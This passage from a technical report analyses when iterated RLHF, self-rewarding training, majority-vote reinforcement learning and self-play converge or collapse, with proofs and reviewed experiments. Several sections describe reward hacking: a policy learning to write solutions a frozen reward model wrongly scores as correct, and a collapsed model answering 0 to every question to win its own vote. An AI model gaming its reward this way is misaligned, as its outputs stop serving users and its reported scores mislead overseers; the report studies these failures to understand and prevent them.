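- The data respond weakly: if the parameters change by $h$, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon h$ in earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.
- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the data or the parameters.
- The loss is strongly convex: it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction.

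If $\varepsilon < \mu/L$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon L/\mu$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $L$ and $\gamma$ for $\mu$.)

The proof compares retraining from two different models. If their parameters differ by $h$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon h$, so the gradients of the two fitting problems differ by at most $L\varepsilon h$. With curvature $\mu$, their minima then differ by at most $L\varepsilon h/\mu$. Retraining is therefore a contraction when $L\varepsilon/\mu < 1$, and by Banach's theorem, repeated retraining converges to a unique fixed point.

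Weak feedback alone doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the parameter lies between −1 and 1, the loss is proportional to $y\theta$, and the data are always $y = \varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so retraining jumps between the two ends of the range forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The Bradley-Terry loss can also lack curvature. For a reward that is linear in its weights, the loss is convex but flat in any direction that the policy's comparisons don't test. A quadratic penalty on the weights restores the curvature. For a neural network, the loss generally isn't even convex.

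A fixed point can exist even if retraining doesn't reach it. Proposition 4.1 guarantees at least one stable model for any finite $\varepsilon$ if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set. In the length example, $w = 0$ is a fixed point for every positive $\kappa$, but at $\kappa = 0.1$ the loop moves away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with finite samples, the model reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there with high probability. The number of samples needed per round grows exponentially with the data's dimension, so the guarantee is impractical for text or images. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows that the uncertainty in each estimate depends on the sampling errors of all earlier rounds. In the simplest case, where each round multiplies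 old errors by 0.9 and adds a new one, the variance levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single round.

Under suitable conditions, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest loss after deployment. But a low loss only means that a reward model predicts annotators' choices well on the outputs they see. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey *Performative Prediction* compares stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model. A much better answer could go unseen because the policy no longer produces it.

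### How far a new reward moves the policy

Wolf and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They argue that iterated RLHF generally violates the first assumption, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. Linear convergence is therefore not guaranteed.

That is certainly true without a KL penalty, since the best policy then produces only the top-scoring output, and a tiny change in reward can change which output that is. But with an exact policy update and a penalty towards a fixed reference, the response has a limit. If no output's reward changes by more than $d$, the policy moves by at most

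$$\frac{d}{2\kappa}$$

in total variation.

To see why, change the reward gradually from $r$ to $r'$, with $s$ running from 0 to 1, and let $p_s$ be the best policy along the way. Write $h(x) = (r'(x)-r(x))/\kappa$, which lies between $-d/\kappa$ and $d/\kappa$. Differentiating the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{d p_s(x)}{ds} = p_s(x)\bigl(h(x)-\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[h]\bigr).$$

The policy therefore moves in total variation at a speed of at most $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_s}\bigl|h-\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[h]\bigr|$. The average distance of $h$ from its mean is at most its standard deviation, which is at most $d/\kappa$ because $h$ is confined to this range. The speed is at most $d/(2\kappa)$ throughout.

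At $\kappa = 0.1$, a reward change of 0.01 moves the policy by at most five percentage points. This bound holds for any number of outputs and any reference policy. However, Wolf and colleagues use $\kappa = 0.0001$, where the bound is informative only if the reward changes by less than 0.0002. So their conclusion is reasonable for their settings, even though the exact update satisfies a sensitivity condition. The bound also doesn't cover PPO, which only approximates the best policy.

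We can combine the bound with the retraining argument for a reward $r(x) = \langle w, \varphi(x)\rangle$, with features of length at most 1 and a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights. If two weight vectors differ by $h$, their policies differ by at most $h/(2\kappa)$ and their distributions of answer pairs by at most $h/\kappa$. The gradient for each pair has length at most 2, so the average gradients differ by at most $4h/\kappa$. One round therefore multiplies the difference between the weights by at most $4/(\kappa\mu)$, and the loop converges to a single joint fixed point if

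$$\kappa\mu > 4.$$

The penalty keeps the norm of the fitted weights below $2/\mu$, so the reward gap between two answers is at most $4/\mu$. Under the condition, training can't change the odds between any two answers by more than a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, relative to the reference. The guarantee therefore covers only loops in which RLHF has a modest effect.

The same bound applies when labels depend on the policy, provided each refit recovers the current standard. Suppose two policies at total variation distance $\delta$ lead to standards that differ by at most $M\delta$. One round then multiplies a difference in reward by at most $M/(2\kappa)$, so the loop converges if $\kappa > M/2$. If there are two outputs with orthogonal features, and taste follows the average features, then $M = 1$. The threshold of 1/2 is exact in this case, because the balanced state is unstable below it.

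### When the reference policy is updated too

Some developers penalise distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. The exact update is then $p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r_t(x)/\kappa}$. This is the same as large-$K$ curation with $\tau = 1/\kappa$, so the policy again accumulates all past rewards.

The bound then applies only to a single round. If two loops start from the same policy and their rewards differ by up to $d$ in every round, their policies can be up to $Td/(2\kappa)$ apart after $T$ rounds, or completely different once that number reaches 1. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem also no longer applies directly, because it assumes that a given reward model always produces the same data, but with a moving reference the data depend on every reward model so far.

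Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an extension in which the data depend on earlier data and retraining targets the distribution they would eventually reach. But under a constant reward, a policy with a moving reference eventually produces only the top-scoring outputs. Zhao and colleagues showed that an arbitrarily small change in reward can replace those outputs entirely. The long-run data can therefore change abruptly even when the next round's data can't.

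Partially resetting the reference each round restores a bound on how far the policy can move. Suppose each new reference combines the log-probabilities of the original policy and the latest one, with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. The influence of a past reward is then multiplied by $1-\omega$ each round, and the total movement is at most $d/(2\omega\kappa)$. At $\omega = 0.1$, the policy can move ten times as far as with a fixed reference.

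Wolf and colleagues also consider starting each round from a policy partway between the previous starting point and the newly trained policy. Nothing in this method pulls the policy back toward the original. If averaging the network weights roughly averages the log-probabilities, the starting point still accumulates every past reward, but more slowly.

### What a joint fixed point requires

Dong and colleagues prove that if the reference moves, the reward at a fixed point is constant over the outputs the policy still produces (Proposition 5.2). With a moving reference, the update leaves the policy unchanged only if it multiplies every output's probability by 1.

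The reward must also be the best fit to the policy's comparisons. If the reward model can score each output separately, each output's predicted average win rate against the policy must equal its actual win rate. A constant reward predicts 50%, so every output that the policy still produces must win exactly half of its comparisons against the policy's outputs. All four fixed points of the earlier preference cycle meet this requirement.

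The proposition is part of a larger argument about the features a reward model uses. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss into an embedding loss, from features that don't distinguish certain answers, and an agreement cost, from preferences that no single score can reproduce. In the three-answer cycle, suppose a feature has the same value for the first and third answers but not for the second. A reward model that uses only this feature must score the first and third answers equally, although people prefer the third by two to one. A richer set of features distinguishes all three answers, but the model must then fit the whole cycle, which no single score can do.

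Training the features and the reward together may not find the best balance. The paper shows that the change in the embedding error from one round to the next equals its covariance with the factors by which the policy update reweights the outputs, and the same holds for the frequency of cycles. Fitting the reward doesn't control the sign of these covariances, so either quantity can grow. At a fixed point, both covariances are zero only because the update no longer reweights the outputs, so both quantities can still be large. In a synthetic test over ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

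With a fixed reference, the first requirement changes to

$$r^*(x) = \kappa \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \text{constant},$$

where $r^*$ now denotes the reward at the fixed point. The reward can therefore keep ranking outputs. The fixed reference can also make a fixed point stable. In the preference cycle with an even reference, the even mixture is stable when $\kappa$ is above about 0.38, whereas it was unstable with a moving reference.

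### The newest comparisons or all of them

Refitting on all comparisons so far changes how fast the reward can move. Suppose that near a fixed point, a small displacement $v$ of the reward leads to a policy whose own comparisons would give a displacement of $av$. If developers use only the newest comparisons, each round multiplies the displacement by $a$. If they pool equal numbers from every round, the new fit is approximately an average over all rounds, and

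$$v_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1-a}{t}\right)v_t.$$

| Response $a$ | Newest comparisons only | All comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (the reward reinforces itself) | Grows by a factor of $a$ each round | Grows roughly like $t^{\,a-1}$ |
| Between −1 and 1 | Dies out | Dies out |
| Below −1 (the reward overshoots) | Grows while alternating in sign | Dies out |

Pooling thus prevents overshooting. In the length example at $\kappa = 0.1$, $a$ is about −3.1. With pooled data, the fitted $w$ goes from 0.04 to −0.04 to 0.01 and is practically zero by the fourth round, whereas fitting on only the newest comparisons made $w$ swing permanently.

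Pooling doesn't stop a reward from reinforcing itself, but it slows the growth, which makes the problem harder to notice. With two orthogonal outputs, taste that matches the average features of the latest policy, and $\kappa = 0.4$, $a$ is 1.25. A small lead then grows by 25% a round on the newest data, but only roughly triples between round 10 and round 1,000 on pooled data.

Pooling also helps with the two data problems. The standard error of 0.06 from 1,000 comparisons falls to 0.006 after 100 rounds of the same size, and the old comparisons preserve annotators' judgments of answers the policy no longer produces. Wolf and colleagues, whose experiments favoured pooling, note that the compute needed to train the reward model grows with the number of rounds. They also test training on a constant-size sample from all rounds, which limits the compute but gives up the steady fall in sampling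 error.

If people's standard changes, old labels bias the reward model toward the previous one. For example, if the standard changes at round 100, half of the pooled comparisons at round 200 still reflect the old standard. Pooling also can't make up for a reward model that is too simple. In the length example, the loop settles on the even split with $w = 0$, so the medium answer still gets no higher score than the others.

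## When the model judges its own outputs

In iterative RLHF, developers could stop refitting the reward model and return to a fixed reward. When one network both writes and scores the outputs, they would have to keep a frozen copy of it as the judge. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after round $t$, the policy is $p_{\theta_t}$, the reward is $r_{\theta_t}$, and the two update equations become one:

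$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t).$$

A joint fixed point is then a setting of the weights that one round of training leaves unchanged. As before, calculations without a named source are original to this report and unreviewed.

### A round of self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues started their self-rewarding loop from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 graded answers whose grades agreed with human rankings.

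In each round, a separate fixed model writes new prompts. The current model writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times, out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades form a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to such pairs without a separate reward model, then produces the next model.

The judge improved along with the policy. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% before the loop to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its answers more than doubled in length, and automatic evaluators tend to favour long answers. Two rounds are too few to show where the loop settles, and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off.

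Training a model on answers can help or harm its judging, depending on how the two tasks share the weights. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single training step. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss for answering and $g_J$ the gradient of the loss for judging. A small step of size $s$ that reduces the answering loss changes the judging loss by about $-s\langle g_A, g_J\rangle$. If the inner product is positive, the judge improves too. If wrong grades distort $g_A$ so much that the inner product becomes negative, the step makes the judge worse, and that judge then grades the next round. Zhu and colleagues leave the proof for many rounds to future work.

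They also measured how much damage the feedback does. They flipped some of the grades that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers to safety questions, until only 72.1% matched GPT-5's grades, which they treated as correct. They then compared two runs that shared the same first update. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing but by only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen, so most of the later damage came from the coupling. The loop improved this model when initial agreement was at least 84.8%, though the threshold varies between models and tasks.

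### The log-probability as the reward

A judge that grades answers against written criteria has no simple formula. The main convergence theorem instead uses the log-probability that the model already assigns to an output, $r_t(x) = \log p_t(x)$. In the large-$K$ limit without reference data, curation then gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{\tau \log p_t(x)} = p_t(x)^{1+\tau}.$$

After $T$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $p_0(x)^{(1+\tau)^T}$. The most likely output wins, whatever its quality.

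Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. At $\tau = 1$, the share of the wrong answer rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds. If the right answer had started at 60% instead, its share would have risen by the same amounts.

The reward gap grows with the policy's lead, so the log-odds double each round instead of rising by a constant amount. An answer that starts with a probability of 51% against 49% passes 99% after seven rounds. If we froze the reward at its starting values, reaching 99% would take about 115 rounds.

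Any policy that gives equal probability to every output it can produce is a joint fixed point, but only those that always produce the same output are stable. With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, the update becomes $p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,p_t(x)^{1/\kappa}$, which is linear in the log-odds. For $\kappa > 1$, it converges to one joint fixed point, proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\kappa/(\kappa-1)}$. With two outputs and $\kappa = 2$, a reference share of 60% becomes 69%. At $\kappa \le 1$, a loop that starts from the reference still ends with only the reference's most likely output.

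### What the convergence guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse this reward with finite data. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of $n$ sampled prompts, and a regression form of DPO fits the next model to the differences in log-probability, with the current model as the reference. With unlimited data, their loss function gives the update above with $\tau = 1/\kappa$. (The objective printed beside it has the KL weight inverted.)

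Their central quantity is the policy condition number, which they write as $\kappa_t$ and which is $C_t$ here to avoid confusion with the KL weight:

$$C_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\max_y p_t(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It averages, over prompts $x$, the inverse of the probability that the model gives its own most likely answer. If that probability is 1% for every prompt, $C_t$ is 100. If the model is always certain, $C_t$ is 1. The paper gives the recursion

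$$C_T \le U + q^T (C_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}},$$

where $U$ is the fixed point of the bound and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. Each round multiplies the excess over $U$ by $q$, so the influence of a poor start fades geometrically. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, and leaving out constants, $q$ is about $1/11$.

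The proof sketch bounds the condition number by a constant plus a multiple of the square root of its previous value. A square root shrinks large numbers quickly. For example, the map $C \mapsto 1 + 0.5\sqrt{C}$ takes 100 to 6, then 2.2, then 1.7, and converges to its fixed point at 1.64.

The exact update shows the cause more directly. Suppose the top answer starts with a probability of 1% and 990 others have 0.1% each. At $\tau = 1$, the ratio of its probability to that of each other answer grows from 10 to 100 after one update and 10,000 after two, so its probability rises to 9% and then 91%. The condition number falls from 100 to 11 and then 1.1.

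Theorem 5.3 bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{C_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of a top answer over its runner-up. The last term carries the poor start and vanishes as $T$ grows.

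As stated, the theorem doesn't prove that many rounds do better than one. Because $c$ also covers the starting round, $C_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the last term is never larger than the one before it. Further rounds, however many, can therefore at most halve the bound. The rest of the bound is still at least of order $\sqrt{C_0/n}$, the rate at which a single round can fail according to the paper's lower bound.

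Correctness also doesn't appear in the theorem, which assumes that the model class contains the exact solution of each round's objective, that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive, and that the KL weight is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The only link to quality is the choice of reward, which rates more probable answers as better. If the policy's top answer is wrong, the judge also scores it highest, since both use the same probabilities, and the theorem still applies but guarantees confidence in a wrong answer.

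Sharpening can still raise measured accuracy. Suppose that on 70% of prompts the right answer is the most likely one and has probability 0.5, and that on the rest it has probability 0.2. A single sample is right 41% of the time at first and 70% after convergence. The accuracy of the most likely answer is 70% throughout.

### Agreement among samples

For questions with short final answers, developers can sample many answers and reward those that match the most common one. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the policy converges geometrically to the initial majority answer, whether or not it is correct. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises every round. The reward stays the same as long as the majority answer does, and each full update multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\kappa}$. Without full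 updates, a rise in every round doesn't guarantee geometric convergence, because the rises could shrink. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition.

A softer version rewards each answer by its share of the samples. As the number of samples grows, that share approaches $p_t(x)$. This is the same reward that a taste with orthogonal features would give if it caught up with the policy in every round, so the stability thresholds for drifting taste also apply here.

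He et al. tested sharpening by training a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Long runs can degrade more than we would expect from sharpening alone. In majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, accuracy at first matched training on correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the runs with their most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern.

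*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a collapsed model, which after 846 steps answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a rotating wheel. Its reasoning reached the right result both times, but every sample ended in 0 and so earned the full reward. The assumption of an unchanging majority failed because the policy and the reward shared weights, so the model could learn one answer that won the vote on every question.

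### Self-play and its false end state

In self-play, the model also writes the tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used one four-billion-parameter model in two roles. The model writes a short Python program and an input as the proposer, then predicts the program's output 16 times as the solver.

The solver's reward for an answer depends either on the share of the 16 answers that agree with it or on whether it matches the program's actual output. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, judged against either the actual output or the output the proposer claims. An optional filter admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always output a single whole number. The table gives the final accuracies.

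| Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Execution | On | 71% | 61% |
| Execution | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Execution | Execution | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Execution | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Execution | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
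| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

Without the filter, the Python solvers rewarded for agreement converged within about 200 steps to answers that almost always agreed but were almost never right. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so once all 16 answers agree, the differences are zero and the gradient vanishes. Any unanimous answer, right or wrong, is therefore a fixed point.

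A proposer that checked its tasks by execution sped up the collapse, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver reaches unanimity sooner. Execution affects only the choice of tasks, and the solver is still rewarded for agreement. Once the solver is always wrong, every runnable task also earns this proposer the full reward, so the reward doesn't steer it toward different tasks. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing two Python runs. In the artificial language, the run with the execution-checked proposer ended higher, at 38% against 18%.

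Every combination of rewards that Pu and colleagues tested was stable with the filter on, and they conclude that filtering the data matters more than the reward. The Python runs support this. The outputs of unfiltered programs depended on chance details such as the order of a set, so even a reward based on execution carried little information. But in the artificial language, solvers rewarded by execution stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. The claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore depends on tasks with ambiguous outputs.

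The filter also has to be strict. When it let through 20% of the invalid programs, the solver trained on agreement still reached 65%, but when it let through 40%, the solver fell to 0.4%. The problem was visible in training accuracy at a lower rate. When the filter let through 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks widened from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test tasks barely changed.

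### When wrong votes cancel

The accuracy of the filtered solvers trained on agreement rose from 14% to 67%. If training made the most common answer to each task more likely, independently of the other tasks, the right answer would have to have been the most common one on about two thirds of the tasks from the start. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another explanation, based on mathematics problems. A training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote on one problem therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on other problems push the weights the same way.

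Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong majority. As the batch grows, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update with correct labels, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how strongly the errors and the correct gradients, respectively, point in a common direction across problems. If the errors share no direction, $\rho_e = 0$ and the misdirection vanishes, no matter how many votes are wrong.

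In five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error. Flipping 30% of the correct labels at random also preserved the direction, but flipping the same share according to a common rule did not. A model that answers 0 to every question makes errors of this rule-based kind. The result applies only to single updates, and training on correct answers still led to better final performance than training on majority votes.

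### What outside information changes

A checker adds a part to the reward that doesn't depend on the policy. Let $r_t(x) = \log p_t(x) + a\,v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the large-$K$ limit, the log-odds $\ell_t$ of the right answer against a wrong one follow

$$\ell_{t+1} = (1+\tau)\,\ell_t + \tau a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_t + a = (1+\tau)^t(\ell_0 + a).$$

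The right answer wins if $\ell_0 > -a$. With two answers, it has to start above 50% if there is no checker ($a = 0$), but only above 12% if $a = 2$. The checker lowers this threshold, but a right answer that starts below it still disappears. If developers drop the log-probability from the reward and use only the checker, the reward is fixed and the right answer wins from any positive starting share. He et al. add that a compiler doesn't become a weaker checker as the model improves.

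Fresh human grades play the same role as $v$, to the extent that they are accurate. Safeguards that use only the model's own votes leave $a$ at zero. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but the reward remains tied to the model's own answers. Pu and colleagues' filter uses outside information to decide which tasks enter training, but it also leaves the equation for each task unchanged.

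People can also supply correct answers as reference data in every round. With two possible answers, $\tau = 1$ and a curated share $\eta$, the share $u$ of the wrong answer follows

$$u_{t+1} = \eta\,\frac{u_t^2}{u_t^2 + (1-u_t)^2}.$$

If human answers make up more than about 17% of the training data, the wrong answer disappears, whatever its initial share. If they make up only 10%, a wrong answer with an initial share above about 57% settles at 89%.

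## What training runs with an updated reward show

Researchers have run several kinds of experiment in which the reward changes while a policy trains against it. They mostly measured output quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about stability. As before, calculations without a named source are this report's own and have not been reviewed.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A frozen "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human annotators. In each round it labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and measured the quality of the trained policy. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

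The experiments tracked over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score under the trained reward model while its gold score stalls or falls. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at such distances. The gap between the trained and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but the gains were small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained.

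Because averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of trained and gold rewards. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy's answers went beyond the kind in the reward model's training data. At a joint fixed point, training would end at the same policy that supplied the newest comparisons, so the renewed divergence suggests that the loop had not reached a joint fixed point after four rounds.

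Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores. A sample from all rounds, the same size as a single round's data, did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Making the sample cover every prompt exactly once added little. Pooling therefore seems to help mostly because it provides more data, about 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000.

Combining reward models worked less well than pooling the data. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or weights of all models so far was not clearly better than using the newest one. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score for each answer came close to the results of pooled data by the fourth round.

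### When the policy doesn't restart

Over-optimisation was hard to undo when each round continued from the previous policy. Policies trained this way over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled the comparisons the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round. Runs that started each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy improved steadily on average, but those that had over-optimised most did not recover.

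These runs were in effect an accidental test of stability. Early training pushed the policy into a bad region, the gold model labelled its bad answers correctly, and training on the corrected reward did not bring it back. That fits the earlier result that a policy with a moving reference accumulates all past rewards. However, Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform after long training. PPO may therefore have been unable to find better answers, even though the corrected reward would have favoured them.

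Restarting avoids this problem but makes the policy's own stability impossible to observe. If someone disturbed the policy at the end of a round, the restart would erase the change and leave only the comparisons that the disturbed policy supplied. In the fourth round, those are a quarter of the pooled data.

### Updating the reward on verified answers

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step instead of once per round. It trains two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with ten passes through 10,000 mathematics problems. The reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads a problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

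Math-Verify, a rule-based program, labels solutions without annotators by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the known one. On a test set, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions because it often can't parse answers in unusual formats. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a solution is wrong.

For this reason, Hong and colleagues use the program mainly to find correct solutions. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and they pick one that the program accepts. A second language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and they confirm that the program rejects the rewrite. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite. If they can't build a valid pair, they skip the problem for that update.

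The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five scores beside it average 29.2%.)

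With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while accuracy on one benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. The policy had learned to write solutions that the reward model wrongly scored as correct. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The gain over Math-Verify alone was only half a percentage point, so the main result is that the updates prevented the collapse. It is less clear how they prevented it, because the wrong solutions in the updates were rewrites, not the policy's own errors.

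The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7%, with fluctuations below 0.5%. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that training the two models together is stable. But the policy exploited the frozen reward model even though that model's accuracy was constant at 89.4%. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show whether the reward model scores the policy's current solutions correctly.

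Steady accuracy also does not show that the reward has stopped changing, because a reward could drift a long way while its accuracy stays the same. Two reward models that are each right on 89.7% of a test set can disagree on up to 20.6% of it if they make different mistakes.

The reference answers also give this loop the unusual advantage of a constant target for the reward model, since whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on the policy. This resembles the earlier case in which annotators' preferences never change, so the run is weak evidence about loops without such a target. Hong and colleagues leave a theory of "co-evolutionary stability" to future work.

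### Ranking against a fixed policy

A reward can also change when the reward model's weights stay the same. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pick the better of two answers, and an answer's reward is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins. In self-competitive ranking, each answer is compared with the current policy's other answers to the same prompt. In anchor-guided ranking, it is compared with answers from a fixed reference policy, which the paper calls anchors.

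If an answer $x$ faces $n$ rivals $a$ from a distribution $q$, its expected reward is

$$r(x) = \alpha\, n\, P_{a \sim q}(x \succ a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With fixed anchors, $q$ never changes, so this is a fixed-reward loop. If the rivals come from the current policy, then $q = p_t$ and the loop is coupled. An answer's reward then falls as its rivals improve, even though the answer is the same. Wang and colleagues argue that this moving target makes training less stable.

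Better rivals don't necessarily change which answers training favours. If the judge's choices follow a Bradley-Terry rule, stronger rivals lower every answer's expected reward but don't change how the answers rank. The training algorithm also subtracts the average reward of the answers to each prompt, which removes any shift they share.

With cyclic preferences, by contrast, fixed anchors keep the lead from rotating, but the winner depends on which answers are common among the anchors. In the earlier three-answer cycle, where each answer beats the next by two to one, suppose 60% of the anchors are the first answer and 20% are each of the others. Counting identical answers as ties, the three answers have win rates of 50%, 43% and 57%. Without a KL penalty or reference data, a loop with this fixed reward ends with only the third answer. If answers were compared with samples from the current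 policy instead, the second answer would start to win once the third became common, and the lead would keep rotating.

Fixed anchors can also become too easy to beat. Suppose two answers have Bradley-Terry scores 4 and 5 points above the anchors. They win 98% and 99% of their comparisons with the anchors, so comparing each answer with eight anchors will usually give both the same reward. Against rivals scored halfway between them, they would win 38% and 62%. A policy trained with old anchors may therefore stop improving because the reward no longer separates its answers.

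In the main experiments, the policy had eight billion parameters, and the judges had three or eight billion. The judges were trained on about 40,500 human-labelled comparisons and stayed fixed during policy training. Each prompt had eight sampled answers and, where the method used them, eight anchors. The table shows win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, for policies that reason before they answer.

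| Source of the reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability of preferring the answer | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Ranking against current samples | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Ranking against fixed anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |

Both rankings beat the baseline, but they differ by less than one percentage point, and which one scores higher depends on the size of the judge. Wang and colleagues say the fixed anchors provide a more stable comparison, but these scores are weak evidence for that. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best validation score, so the reported results would not show whether a run deteriorated after that checkpoint.

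Self-competitive ranking also shows that a flat reward curve can be misleading. Comparing eight answers in pairs always produces 28 wins, an average of 3.5 per answer. At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, the average ranking reward is therefore always 0.35, whether the policy improves or gets worse.

### Training a new policy on the final reward

Another way to test a reward is to train a different policy with it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a finding by McKinney et al. (2023) that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch with a different random seed.

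A reward learned alongside one policy can fail when it is used to train a new one, because the comparisons cover only what the first policy produced during training. Suppose a reward model correctly scores a good answer at 1 but wrongly scores a bad one at 2. If the first policy never samples the bad answer, no comparison corrects the mistake, and neither the policy nor the reward changes. If a new policy then starts by giving both answers equally often and is trained on this reward with a KL weight of $\kappa = 0.1$, the optimal policy almost never gives the good answer.

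Retraining can also fail at the start. If developers last refitted the reward model only on good outputs, it may wrongly rank the poor outputs that a new policy produces at first.

With the exact RLHF update, the random seed wouldn't matter, because the reward and the reference policy determine a single best policy. The first policy in the example stays unchanged only because real training updates a policy on the outputs it samples. That policy and its reward therefore look like a joint fixed point in practice, though they aren't one under the exact update.

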